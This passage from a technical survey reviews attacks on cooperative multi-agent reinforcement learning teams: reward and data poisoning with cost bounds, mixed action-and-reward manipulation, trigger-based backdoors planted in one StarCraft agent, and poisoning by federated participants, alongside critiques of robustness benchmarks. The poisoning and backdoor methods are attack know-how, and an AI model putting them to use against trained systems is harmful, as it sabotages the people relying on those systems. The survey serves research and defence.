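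The study's random control randomizes only which messages are altered. The study doesn't test random changes of the same size or blocked messages, so it can't separate the harm of a misleading message from the loss of a useful one. A victim that acts wrongly also stops contributing, and measuring that part of the harm would require a comparison with an idle receiver. The crashes at the junctions are the clearest sign of further harm, because a vehicle that drives into another does more harm than one that only fails to arrive, although a vehicle that stopped at random in the middle of a junction might cause crashes too.

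The RIAL results also depend on letting the attacker send messages that no agent would produce. Each valid message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so neighbouring valid messages are 2 apart. Standen and colleagues suggest replacing any invalid message with the nearest valid one. An attacker limited to a change of 1 can reach at most the midpoint between two valid messages, so this replacement would undo any smaller change.

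## Poisoned training data: proofs and experiments

The attacks described so far target a team that has finished training. Data poisoning happens earlier, and the attacker may have lost all access by the time the team acts. Centralised training collects rewards and experience from the whole team in one place, and an attacker could alter them at several points.

| What the attacker alters | When | What it affects |
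|---|---|---|
| The shared reward | while the team plays | every agent's loss |
| Stored transitions | between playing and learning | every update that draws the altered records |
| A logged dataset | before training starts | all learning, if the agents collect no data of their own |
| One participant's experience or model updates | throughout training | the shared networks, according to that participant's weight |

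In VDN, one false reward can distort the scores of all the robots. Suppose both pallet robots push to B and each has a score of 3. The scores add up to the true reward of 6, so the error is zero. If an attacker changes the stored reward to 0, minimizing the squared error lowers both scores equally. Repeated training on that record would bring each score to 0.

The way an attacker's budget is counted also depends on when the attack happens. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes changes made during data collection from changes to a finished dataset. If an attacker swaps robot 1's "look" for a push at step 2 during collection, the episode ends and the later steps never happen. Editing the same entry in a stored record leaves the later steps unchanged. The budget therefore limits the number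 of altered episodes during collection and the number of altered transitions in a finished dataset. Changing one step in every 50-step episode poisons 2% of the transitions but 100% of the episodes.

### The cheapest way to make a policy dominant

*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that learn from a logged dataset. Each learner sees the states, the joint actions and its own rewards. The attacker can change only the rewards, and aims to make the learners adopt a chosen joint policy $\pi^\dagger$ with the smallest total change to them.

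Predicting what every possible algorithm would learn is impractical, so the attacker makes each target action dominant, meaning that it is the learner's best action whatever the others do. For a game with one state and one step, the attacker solves

$$\min_{r^\dagger}\ \lVert r^0 - r^\dagger \rVert_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_i^\dagger(\pi_i^\dagger, a_{-i}) - R_i^\dagger(a_i, a_{-i}) \geq \iota$$

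for every learner $i$, every action $a_i$ other than the target, and every combination $a_{-i}$ of the others' actions. Here $r^0$ and $r^\dagger$ are the original and poisoned rewards, and $R_i^\dagger(a)$ is the average poisoned reward that the data show for learner $i$ after joint action $a$. The margin $\iota$ is a small positive number, and every poisoned reward must stay between $-b$ and $b$. This is a linear program, so standard software can find the cheapest attack.

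Wu and colleagues use a small game to show why the attacker should consider the learners together. Each cell lists learner 1's reward, then learner 2's.

| | Learner 2 plays 1 | Learner 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Learner 1 plays 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Learner 1 plays 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play action 1. If its partner plays action 1, learner 1 gets a reward of 3 for action 1 and 2 for action 2. If its partner plays action 2, learner 1 gets 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. Action 1 is therefore better by one point whatever the partner does, and the same holds for learner 2. Since action 1 is already dominant for both learners, the attacker doesn't need to change the data.

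An attacker who treats each learner as a separate single-agent problem ignores the partner's action and sees only that action 1 has earned 3 or 1 and action 2 has earned 2 or 0. Suppose the two matching pairs, (1, 1) and (2, 2), appear 100 times each in the data, and the two mismatched pairs appear 900 times each. Action 1 then averages $0.1 \times 3 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.2$ for each learner, and action 2 averages $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.8$. To reverse this ranking, the attacker would add 0.6 to each of 1,000 rewards for each learner, a total of 1,200 plus a margin, even though the game needed no change.

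With several states and steps, the attacker works backwards from the last step, because an action's value includes what follows it. Many offline learners also allow for uncertainty in their estimates. The attacker therefore has to make the lowest plausible value of the target action exceed the highest plausible value of any alternative. A solution exists if

$$\iota \leq 2b - (H+1)\rho$$

for every state, step and joint action, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\rho$ is the uncertainty in the estimated reward. Since $\rho$ shrinks with the square root of the number of records, the records needed for each combination grow roughly with the square of the episode length.

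### What a shared reward changes

In Wu and colleagues' setting, each learner has its own reward, which the attacker can change separately, whereas a cooperative team shares one reward. In the last step of the earlier pallet task, both robots know that exit A is open, and the team receives 8 if both push to A, 6 if both push to B, and −12 if they push to different exits. Suppose the attacker wants both robots to push to B and the data contain each combination of actions 100 times.

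If each robot had its own copy of the reward, the attacker would have to close the 20-point gap between 8 and −12 for each robot separately, which would take a total reward change of 4,000 plus the margin. With one shared reward, lowering the reward for (A, A) to just below −12 makes B dominant for both robots at once and takes a total change of 2,000. Each robot's best action then no longer depends on what its teammate does at the same time, a dependence that QMIX cannot represent, so the poisoned task is easier for QMIX to learn than the true one.

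An attacker who knew that the team would find the best joint action could change the rewards far less. Lowering the reward for (A, A) from 8 to just below 6 takes a total change of about 200 points. But pushing to A would still be the best response to a partner who pushes to A, so some learners could still settle on (A, A). The attack needs the other 1,800 points because it assumes little about the algorithm.

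The amount of poisoning required can grow exponentially with the number of agents, because each agent's target action has to be best against every combination of the others' actions. Wu and colleagues construct games in which this amount is at least proportional to $nA^{n-1}$ for $n$ learners with $A$ actions each. With five agents and 11 actions each, as on 2s3z, each agent's target action would have to be best against 14,641 combinations of its teammates' actions.

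The guarantee also requires every joint action to appear in the data at every state and step. Without that coverage, no change of rewards can steer some learners, such as one that assumes the best about any joint action missing from the data. One state on 2s3z has $11^5 = 161{,}051$ joint actions before the action mask removes any, so 10 million steps of play could fully cover at most 62 states. The proof also assumes that the learners see the full state and will play a dominant equilibrium if one exists.

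### The limits of changing only rewards or only actions

In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Lai (2023) consider agents that learn while they play. An attacker positioned between the agents and the environment can replace an action before it takes effect or change a reward before the agent receives it. An attack counts as efficient and successful if both the total manipulation (the number of replaced actions plus the size of the changes to rewards) and the number of times agents depart from the target policy grow more slowly than the number of steps.

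The attacker therefore can't interfere when the agents follow the target policy, or the total manipulation would grow with every step. Under this restriction, no attack that only replaces actions can succeed for some games and target policies. The same is true of attacks that only change rewards, if the changed rewards must stay within the original range. In both proofs, the target is the worst outcome for some agent. For example, an attacker can't teach the pallet robots to snap the pallet by changing rewards within the range from −12 to 8, because snapping it gives −12 and the attacker can't make any alternative look worse.

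These limits are less restrictive for a team than for agents with opposed interests. An attacker who replaces agents' actions can succeed if every state has some joint action that is worse for every agent than following the target policy. Agents with opposed interests may have no such action, but agents that share one reward lack one only in states where the target policy is already the worst choice.

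Suppose again that exit A is open and the target is for both robots to push to B. Whenever at least one robot does something else, Liu and Lai's attack randomly carries out either the target or the worst joint action. The target's chance is one half if neither robot complied and three quarters if one did. These are the average rewards that the robots experience:

| | Robot 2 pushes to A | Robot 2 pushes to B |
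|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 pushes to A** | −3 | 1.5 |
| **Robot 1 pushes to B** | 1.5 | 6 |

Pushing to B is now better for each robot whatever the other does, although every reward is genuine. When the task has several steps, the proof that the total cost stays small also requires the value at stake at each step to be at least as large as the largest amounts at stake in all later steps combined.

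Combining both kinds of change removes most of these conditions. In the mixed attack, an agent that departs from the target has its action replaced with the target action and receives a reward of 0, the lowest possible. The false reward makes the departure look bad, and the replacement stops it from leading to a better state. The attacker needs to know the target but nothing else about the game or the learning algorithm. With $n$ agents and rewards between 0 and 1, Liu and Lai prove that

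$$\text{departures} \leq \frac{n\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{min}}, \qquad \text{cost} \leq \frac{2n\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{min}}$$

Here $R_{min}$ is the lowest average reward that any agent gets for following the target. $\mathcal{R}(T)$ is the upper limit on an agent's regret, meaning how much more it could have earned over $T$ steps with the best fixed policy against the same teammates. If $R_{min} = 0.5$ and the regret limit is $\sqrt{T}$, two agents depart from the target at most 4,000 times in a million steps, at a cost of at most 8,000. Over 100 million steps, both limits are only ten times larger, so the agents depart from the target less and less often.

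The bounds are useless when $R_{min}$ is zero, so they still don't cover a target that gives an agent the lowest possible reward. They also assume that each agent has its own reward. If the data contains a single team reward and the attacker sets it to 0 whenever any agent departs from the target, agents that complied are punished too. The poisoned game then resembles the foraging task, where an agent gains nothing by loading unless its partner loads too. The target would remain the best joint policy, but it would no longer be the only equilibrium.

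If the attacker has a goal but doesn't know which policy would achieve it, Liu and Lai add an exploration phase. During this phase, the attacker chooses every action itself and reports the maximum reward to every agent while it searches for a good target policy. If training lasts a million episodes, the exploration phase in the proof takes 10,000 of them.

### Backdoors in StarCraft teams

Experiments on poisoned teams have focused on backdoors, which stay hidden until a trigger appears. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, 2021) showed that in two-player contests an opponent's actions could serve as the trigger, with no need to edit the victim's observations. Activating the backdoor lowered the victim's win rate by 17% to 37% across four environments.

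MARNet, by Chen, Zheng and Gong (2023), brought backdoor attacks to cooperative teams. According to *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), MARNet plants a backdoor in every agent, changes the team reward to encourage the agents' worst actions, and uses a pretrained expert model to guide the poisoned agents. Every agent misbehaves as soon as it sees the trigger. *BLAST* also describes two attacks that corrupt only one agent. One activates the backdoor when agents are a certain distance apart, and the other needs an additional network to decide when to activate it.

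BLAST also corrupts one agent, but its trigger is a short sequence of movements by an enemy unit near that agent. The harmful behaviour starts after the sequence ends and lasts for a set period. The attacker takes a fully trained team and retrains one agent while keeping the others frozen. The attacker inserts the trigger into 5% of training episodes on the maps 8m and 3m (eight and three Marines a side) and 2% on 2s3z.

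During the attack period, the attacker replaces the corrupted agent's reward with two others. The first rewards the agent for bringing its teammates' observations closer to those recorded in the team's worst moment, and the second rewards it for changing their next actions. The attacker calculates the second reward by rewinding the simulator and comparing what the teammates do after the corrupted agent's action with what they would have done after a normal one.

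| Map | Algorithm | Clean team's win rate | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, triggered | Triggered return, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 10.05 |
| 8m | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% | 9.67 |
| 8m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 11.24 |
| 3m | VDN | 97.4% | 95.5% | 0% | 2.73 |
| 3m | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% | 2.28 |
| 3m | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% | 5.92 |
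| 2s3z | VDN | 95.1% | 93.6% | 4.3% | 9.98 |
| 2s3z | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% | 9.86 |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% | 11.70 |

Fang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the fall in win rate from the clean team to the triggered team, divided by the clean team's win rate. For VDN on 8m, this is 97%, but the same calculation using returns instead of win rates gives 49%. An earlier version of the attack, *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), tested VDN and QMIX on 8m. It reports the same clean win rates for that map as the later paper, so the two papers' baselines probably aren't independent.

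### What clean and triggered scores can show

A backdoor is hard to notice if the team scores almost as well as before when the trigger is absent. In these experiments, the clean win rate fell by 1.5 to 7.1 percentage points, and MAPPO lost the most on each map. Distinguishing the backdoored MAPPO team on 2s3z from its clean version with 80% reliability would take about 160 test battles per team, and doing the same for VDN on 8m would take about 2,200. The usual test of 32 battles is too small to detect these drops reliably, and a customer who bought the team would probably have no clean version for comparison.

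Existing detectors also did poorly. Two methods that look for unusual activity inside the network failed to separate triggered from normal inputs in the VDN team on 8m. BIRD, which reconstructs a likely trigger and looks for a sudden drop in reward, found the backdoor in only two of the nine combinations of map and algorithm. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the delay between BLAST's trigger and its harmful behaviour.

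To measure a backdoor's effect properly, a study needs to score both the clean and the backdoored team, each with and without the trigger. BLAST's metrics use three of these four scores and leave out the clean team's score with the trigger. This probably makes the attack look slightly weaker than it is, because an enemy unit isn't fighting while it performs the trigger.

The lack of a test with an idle agent is a more serious omission. On 2s3z, the triggered QMIX team won 1.9% of its battles with a return of 9.86. When Lin and colleagues made a Stalker act at random on the same map, their QMIX team won 3.4% with a return of 11.10. As far as two separate experiments can be compared, the backdoor therefore did only a little more damage than losing one useful unit.

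The very low returns on 3m also have a simple explanation, which is that one Marine does nothing. A Marine has 45 points of health, so the raw points on that map add up to 365, and a return of 2.28 corresponds to about 42 points of damage. If one Marine does nothing while the other two fight three equal enemies, the two deal about 30 points of damage before the first dies, and the survivor deals another 15. This rough calculation ignores movement, but its total of 45 is close to the triggered team's 42.

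Some evidence suggests that the corrupted agent also misled its teammates. In replays, it left the battle but stayed within their sight, and some followed it into bad positions. The clean agents moved more and concentrated their fire less. With VDN on 8m, the attack success rate was 84.4% with only the reward based on the worst moment, 16.4% with only the reward for changing teammates' actions, and 96.7% with both. Rewarding influence over teammates therefore seems to have added to the damage, but it was not an effective attack alone.

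Fang and colleagues also tested Pursuit, in which eight agents try to surround ten evaders. They compared a clean episode with a triggered one that used the same random seed. Most agents' rewards did not recover quickly after the attack ended, because the corrupted agent had drawn teammates away from the remaining evaders. This is a failure of resilience as well as robustness, though one pair of episodes can't show how common it is.

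BLAST's attacker runs the retraining, so it controls all the data and needs access to the simulator and the teammates' policies. The 5% poisoning rate is therefore not comparable to the share of data an outsider could poison. An attacker could have this control if a customer outsources training or if one user supplies an agent for a joint system. However, the retraining happens after the team's centralised training has ended, so the experiment can't show how poisoning spreads through a mixing network or a centralised critic.

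### Poison from one participant

An attacker that contributes only part of the training has less control. *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Rathi and Etesami, 2023) studies this case in federated learning, where participants train on private data and send only their updated models to a server. The server combines the models and sends the result back for further training. The attacker controls a few participants and alters the states, actions or rewards in their data, within a limit. It can see those participants' data and the shared model, but not the honest participants' data.

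For actor-critic methods, each corrupted participant keeps two critics. It trains a private one on true rewards, which the attacker uses to estimate how good the policy really is, and a public one on altered rewards, which it sends to the server. The researchers prove that their method can lower the shared model's performance. They also tested it on six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole and making simulated robots run. They report that a few malicious participants could poison the whole system and that the method did more damage than simpler attacks.

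Several participants can also divide a backdoor among themselves. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, consider agents that train separately and then average their policies. Each malicious agent responds to one part of the trigger, so its policy looks less suspicious than one containing the whole backdoor. Averaging the policies combines the parts into the complete backdoor.

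The paper illustrates this with a maze. An obstacle that blocks the shortest path is split in two, and each attacker trains with one half. An honest agent that learns from both attackers then takes a longer route even when the maze has no obstacle. This shows how two partial changes can combine, though it isn't a backdoor by the usual definition, since the behaviour appears without a trigger.

According to Gao and colleagues' theorem, the averaged policy closely approximates the intended backdoor if the trigger changes only features that hardly vary in normal play and the policy responds smoothly to changes in its input. They try to prove this by showing that the difference between the two policies stays below a constant. This bound is informative only if the constant is smaller than the change in behaviour that the trigger is supposed to cause. Their experiments use Atari games.

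In both studies, the participants solve copies of the same single-agent task. They have no teammates to coordinate with and no shared reward, so "multi-agent" describes only how they train. Unlike a federated server, a central trainer in CTDE receives the agents' observations and actions, so it could notice if one robot reported that exit A was blocked while the others reported that it was open.

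Two attacks come closer to cooperative training. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker teaches a victim to respond badly to certain trigger actions by making that response lead to reward during training. The attacker needs no access to the victim's private training information, and the paper describes the method as applicable to cooperative tasks. The attack in *Model and Method* interferes with how actions are sampled while a cooperative team is learning, within a limit meant to keep the honest agents from noticing. The paper argues that attacks on already trained teams may exaggerate the damage because the learner had no chance to adapt.

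None of these experiments has a team member falsify the experience it sends to a central trainer. MARLSafe includes a test that flips rewards, but that requires a different kind of access. A direct test could have one of the five agents on 2s3z report false observations during QMIX training, with and without parameter sharing, and then measure the team's performance with accurate observations. One control would discard that agent's data to measure the effect of losing its contribution to training. A second would use random errors of the same size to test whether it matters which false observations the agent reports.

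Existing guarantees might not cover a team in which even one agent's records are poisoned. For single-agent learning, Liu, Cullen and colleagues add noise during training so that no small group of records can change the policy much. They report a guarantee that performance falls by no more than 50% when up to 7% of the data is poisoned. In a five-agent team that shares a network, one agent supplies 20% of the individual records, which is above that 7% limit.

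### Where the proofs and experiments meet

If the state includes the trigger, a backdoor can be written as one of Wu and colleagues' target policies, one that acts normally when the trigger is absent and harmfully when it is present. But their attacker changes only rewards, and their guarantee requires data for every state, so an attacker could not use their method to install a trigger that never occurs in the dataset. The attacker would have to add episodes containing the trigger, as BLAST does.

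The learners also differ. Liu and Lai's bounds apply to algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, whereas Fang and colleagues retrained their VDN and QMIX agents with 5% random actions throughout. If five agents with 11 available actions explored at that rate, they would depart from any target about 0.23 times per step however long they trained. Because the exploration rate is fixed, the mixed attack would have to keep intervening and the total manipulation would grow in proportion to training time, although the agents could still learn the target.

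Level-Based Foraging is small enough to test the proofs experimentally. On a 5×5 grid with one item in a fixed place, two agents have 552 possible arrangements and 36 joint actions, or about 20,000 combinations, which a dataset could cover completely. Researchers could calculate the smallest change to the rewards that should make the agents adopt the attacker's target policy, train VDN, QMIX and MAPPO on the altered data, and check how often each team adopts it. They could then limit what the agents see or remove some combinations from the data to find out which of the proofs' assumptions the attack depends on.

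## Studies that test several kinds of manipulation

Most of the experiments described so far use only one kind of manipulation, so they can't show whether a team that withstands false observations would also withstand a traitor. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested the same two algorithms against three kinds. They argue that a team is robust only if it withstands all three, because an attacker can choose whichever kind works.

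### Three tests on StarCraft

Their framework, MARLSafe, tests QMIX and MAPPO on two maps, 2s3z and 11m. The second is a version of 10m_vs_11m with one more allied Marine, so that each side has 11. In the observation test, FGSM shifts every feature by 0.05 to weaken the agent's preferred action $a^*$:

$$o' = o - 0.05 \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_o Q(o, a^*)\big)$$

In the reward test, the attacker reverses the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in every training episode but does not interfere after training. In the action test, the attacker takes over one agent, the "traitor", and trains it by Q-learning while its teammates' policies stay fixed. The traitor sees only its own observations, gains reward when allies are hurt or die, and loses reward when enemies do. The table shows win rates over 32 battles, with the average team return in brackets.

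| Map | Algorithm | No attack | Observation test | Reward test | Action test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | QMIX | 96.88% (19.7) | 9.38% (11.9) | 0% (5.3) | 0% (10.1) |
| 2s3z | MAPPO | 100% (20.0) | 65.62% (17.9) | 0% (0.0) | 0% (11.6) |
| 11m | QMIX | 100% (20.0) | 0% (9.8) | 0% (0.0) | 6.25% (9.9) |
| 11m | MAPPO | 100% (20.0) | 31.25% (14.6) | 0% (5.9) | 0% (10.5) |

According to the paper's text, the observation test brought both algorithms' win rates below 15%, but its table shows that only QMIX fell that far. MAPPO still won 65.62% of its battles on 2s3z and 31.25% on 11m.

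Guo and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the network used only in training (QMIX's mixing network or MAPPO's critic), because the agents' own networks have the same structure. The test is too weak to support this. FGSM lowers the preferred action's score without ensuring that another action overtakes it, so it may simply have been less suited to attacking MAPPO. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. MAPPO won 18 more battles than QMIX on 2s3z, a gap too large to be luck in the battles, but one unusually good or bad training run could explain it. Guo and colleagues also conclude that QMIX resisted the traitor better on 11m, based on two wins in 32 battles against none for MAPPO.

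The traitor on 2s3z is a Stalker, like the victim in the experiment by Lin and colleagues. It did about as much damage and behaved in much the same way, hiding behind its team and walking forward to die once the others were dead. On 11m, Guo and colleagues point out that ten Marines trained as a team of ten beat 11 enemies almost every time, so losing one Marine's firepower doesn't have to mean defeat. But the ten loyal Marines in the test had trained in a team of 11. They may have lost because the traitor misled them, or because they had never learned to fight without an eleventh Marine. Testing them with an idle Marine in the traitor's place would have separated these explanations.

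### Why flipped rewards teach agents to flee

After the reward test, many agents ran from the enemy until time ran out and they lost. The attacker turns the largest rewards into penalties. In SMAC, these rewards come from winning, killing an enemy and dealing heavy damage, so agents learn to avoid all three.

The rule can also leave a team that has started to flee with no reason to fight again. If a battle lasts 60 steps and the team deals damage in only five of them, the largest 10% of rewards cover six steps, including all five with damage. Each of those five steps therefore brings a penalty, while running away still earns 0.

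Guo and colleagues also argue that allied deaths lower the reward, so the attacker does not flip it and agents would learn to stay alive. However, SMAC's standard reward has no penalty for losing units, and MAPPO's team on 11m lost all 11 Marines. Its return of 5.9 corresponds to nearly half of the enemy army's total health, yet it killed only 0.16 enemies per battle. The team therefore spread its shots widely, which is expected if the attacker flipped the reward for each kill but not many of the smaller rewards for damage.

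The 10% budget covers the most informative rewards. If the attacker instead flipped the sign of each reward at random with probability 0.1, a reward of $r$ would be worth $0.9r - 0.1r = 0.8r$ on average, which would slow learning but leave the best policy unchanged. A control with random flips would have shown how much of the harm comes from choosing the largest rewards. The percentage of altered steps also doesn't measure the size of the changes. On 2s3z, flipping the victory bonus alone changes a battle's total reward by 7.8 points.

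### The 82,620 evaluations

Simin Li, who worked on both MARLSafe and the AMI attack, also led a far larger study. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, published at NeurIPS 2025, compares three algorithms: MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that gives each agent its own policy and updates the agents one after another. The researchers calculate the size of the study as

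$$5 \text{ seeds} \times 27 \text{ test settings} \times 18 \text{ tasks} \times 34 \text{ configurations} = 82{,}620$$

Each trained team is tested in 27 settings: one undisturbed test, 13 tests of robustness and 13 of resilience. Most of the 82,620 "experiments" are therefore repeated evaluations of the same teams, and the formula implies 3,060 trained teams. Each configuration changes one training choice from a common default. The exact total is unclear because the formula has no factor for the three algorithms, and the options listed in the paper would give 69 configurations across them. The work took about 230,000 GPU hours, far more than any other experiment described here.

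| Environment | Tasks | What the agents do | Approximate episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterous hands | 6 | two robot hands push, stack, throw and catch objects | 80 steps |
| Quadrotor swarm | 6 | small drones fly to their goals without colliding | 1,600 steps |
| Traffic | 3 | traffic lights manage a 5×5 grid of junctions, or vehicles keep their distance in a convoy | 1,000 steps |
| Voltage | 3 | 6 to 38 solar inverters keep a power grid's voltage within limits | 200 steps |

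The paper calls these "real-world environments" because they simulate existing robots or use data from real networks, but all the tests ran in simulation. The researchers left out the one traffic task modelled on a real city, Monaco, because its agents have different observations and actions. The tasks still broaden the evidence considerably, since they include continuous control, long episodes and up to 38 agents, and none has a scripted enemy army that can exploit a team's mistakes.

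### How the study defines robustness and resilience

With $\pi$ for the fixed policy and $u$ for the disturbance, the study writes robustness as

$$J^{robust}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_0}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \ \Big|\ s_0\Big]$$

Resilience counts the rewards from time $t_u$, when the disturbance has left the team in state $s_u$:

$$J^{resilience}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\ \mathbb{E}_{s_u}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \ \Big|\ s_{t_u} = s_u\Big]$$

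The inner expectation in the second formula depends only on $\pi$, because the team is no longer under attack. In practice, the researchers start a new episode from the state that a team reached under attack.

Two drone tasks show that a team can be robust or resilient without being both. In one, two drones under an observation attack flew close to their goals but couldn't hold their positions. They reached the goals normally once the attack stopped, so the team was resilient but not robust. In the other task, a team coped with extra and larger obstacles but did badly when it restarted close to its goal, so it was robust but not resilient. One drone accelerated too hard, overshot and had to turn back, apparently because the team had trained with more distant starts. The paper's appendix swaps the headings of these two cases.

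The second case also shows a weakness in the resilience test. Each team starts from the disturbed states it reached itself, so two teams don't face the same recovery problem. A team that resists the attack well may start from an easier position, or from an unfamiliar one near the goal. Starting every team from a common set of disturbed states would keep the effects of the earlier attack out of the measure of recovery.

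### Thirteen disturbances

The disturbances affect observations, actions or the environment.

| Target | Disturbance | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Gaussian noise | adds random errors |
| Observations | greedy attack | uses the policy's gradients to push its action probabilities as far as possible from normal at each step |
| Observations | learned attack | uses an adversary that has learned to reduce the return over the whole episode |
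| Actions | random | replaces actions with random ones |
| Actions | greedy | substitutes the action with the lowest estimated value or, without such estimates, the least likely action |
| Actions | learned | substitutes the actions of a policy trained to minimise the team's reward |
| Environment | changed parameters | draws 50 sets of values for properties such as mass or speed and keeps the worst result |

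The researchers applied each of the first six disturbances in two ways, to all agents with a budget of 0.1 and to one agent with a budget of 0.2. Together with the environment test, this makes 13. For actions, the budget $\epsilon$ is the weight of the harmful policy $\hat\pi$ in a mixture:

$$\pi' = (1 - \epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,\hat\pi$$

With a budget of 0.2, one agent follows the harmful policy in a fifth of its steps on average. For the learned attack on one agent, however, the appendix gives a probability of 1, which would be a very different threat model because the attacker would control the agent completely.

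The budgets for one agent and for all agents aren't equivalent in every task either. In a team of two, a budget of 0.1 on both agents replaces an average of 0.2 actions per step, the same as a budget of 0.2 on one. On the power grid with 38 inverters, a budget of 0.1 on all of them replaces 3.8 actions per step, 19 times as many as a budget of 0.2 on one. The "one agent" and "all agents" tests can therefore differ in total interference as well as in the number of agents disturbed, and the ratio varies by task.

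The environment test differs from the definition of robustness in two ways. It reports the worst of 50 draws, whereas the definition averages over disturbances. It also varies some parameters that are part of the scoring, such as the reward for rotating an object, the penalty for a collision and the length of a drone episode. A draw that cuts the reward for rotation by 30% can therefore lower the return even if the hands move exactly as before.

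### The link with undisturbed performance

Configurations that scored well without a disturbance generally scored well with one, especially under changes to observations or the environment. This link weakened as disturbances did more damage, and the relationship was close, with a correlation of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience. The researchers conclude that improving ordinary performance is enough for mild uncertainty, but severe disturbances need dedicated methods.

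Part of this pattern follows from the definition. The robustness score is the undisturbed return $J$ minus some loss $L$. If the loss is unrelated to $J$, the correlation between the two scores is

$$\mathrm{corr}(J,\ J - L) = \frac{\sigma_J}{\sqrt{\sigma_J^2 + \sigma_L^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation across configurations. If losses vary a tenth as much as undisturbed returns, the correlation is 0.995. It drops to 0.71 if they vary equally and to 0.45 if losses vary twice as much. A mild disturbance causes small losses, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed even if good teams are no better at resisting interference. Correlating the undisturbed return with the loss would show whether good ordinary performance protects a team.

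The trend was also weak for action disturbances (0.37 for robustness, not significant). It became significant, at 0.69, only when the researchers excluded MADDPG, which resisted interference with a single agent's actions unusually well. Because they excluded it after seeing the results, the remaining trend is a hypothesis to test in a new experiment.

Overall, the three algorithms didn't differ significantly in robustness or resilience, but MADDPG did better under action disturbances, while MAPPO and HAPPO did better under observation disturbances. The researchers attribute MADDPG's advantage to the noise it adds to its own actions throughout training, which is plausible because the agents learn with teammates that keep making small errors. They attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO partly to a centralised critic, but MADDPG also has one, so something else must explain the difference.

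### Does robustness carry over?

To test whether a team that resists one disturbance also resists others, the researchers calculated how strongly scores under each pair of disturbances were correlated. Scores under two kinds of observation disturbance, for example, were more strongly correlated than scores under an observation disturbance and an action disturbance. Scores under two disturbances to a single agent were also more strongly correlated than scores under a disturbance to one agent and a disturbance to the whole team.

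The paper calls the different types "uncorrelated", but its tests show only that correlations are weaker between types than within them, and a weaker correlation can still be positive. The analysis also appears to count most correlations twice. Thirteen disturbances form 78 pairs, but the statistics reported for the first comparison imply 156 values. The statistics for the second comparison imply 144 values, the size of a full 12×12 table that includes each disturbance's perfect correlation with itself.

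If each pair were counted once, the difference between observations, actions and environment would still be significant. But by a rough calculation, the p-value for the difference between one agent and all agents would rise to about 0.16 for robustness and 0.08 for resilience, above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence that robustness does not carry over from one type of disturbance to another is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that it does not carry over from the whole team to one agent.

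These correlations come from teams that had not been trained to resist any manipulation. The researchers cite two defences as further support. EIR-MAPPO, trained against harmful actions, remained vulnerable to altered observations, and M3DDPG, trained against small disturbances to every agent, failed against a large disturbance to one agent. These examples are more relevant to someone choosing a defence, because the teams were trained to be robust. Whether or not a team has had such training, a good score against one attack is weak evidence that it is robust in general.

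### Training choices that help or hurt

The study varies 15 training choices, such as the size of the networks and the learning rate. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these choices affected performance more than the algorithm did. Averaged over tasks, four changes improved undisturbed performance, robustness and resilience together:

- stopping early, which means keeping the best version of a team seen during training instead of the last one;
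- letting the critic learn faster than the actors;
- using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the network that passes on a weak signal where the standard ReLU passes none;
- encouraging more exploration in MAPPO and HAPPO.

Three common techniques lowered all three scores on average: parameter sharing, generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which blends advantage estimates over several time steps, and PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets. The researchers suggest that errors in GAE's value estimates build up when rewards are irregular. They also suggest that a shared policy works poorly for agents with different roles and is more easily disrupted when a disturbance affects teammates.

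To check these three surprising results, they trained MAPPO on six tasks from older benchmarks and switched off one technique at a time. They measured returns without any disturbance and averaged them over five seeds.

| Task | Default | Sharing off | GAE off | PopArt off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Listener | −11.48 | −11.40 | −11.39 | −11.39 |
| Spread | −27.56 | −27.25 | −26.12 | −31.86 |
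| SMAC, 3m | 18.62 | 11.58 | 18.80 | 18.75 |
| SMAC, 2s3z | 28.74 | 25.21 | 28.07 | 28.80 |
| MuJoCo, Ant 4x2 | 12,256 | 17,261 | 8,253 | 8,716 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah 6x1 | 19,273 | 28,280 | 6,629 | 8,876 |

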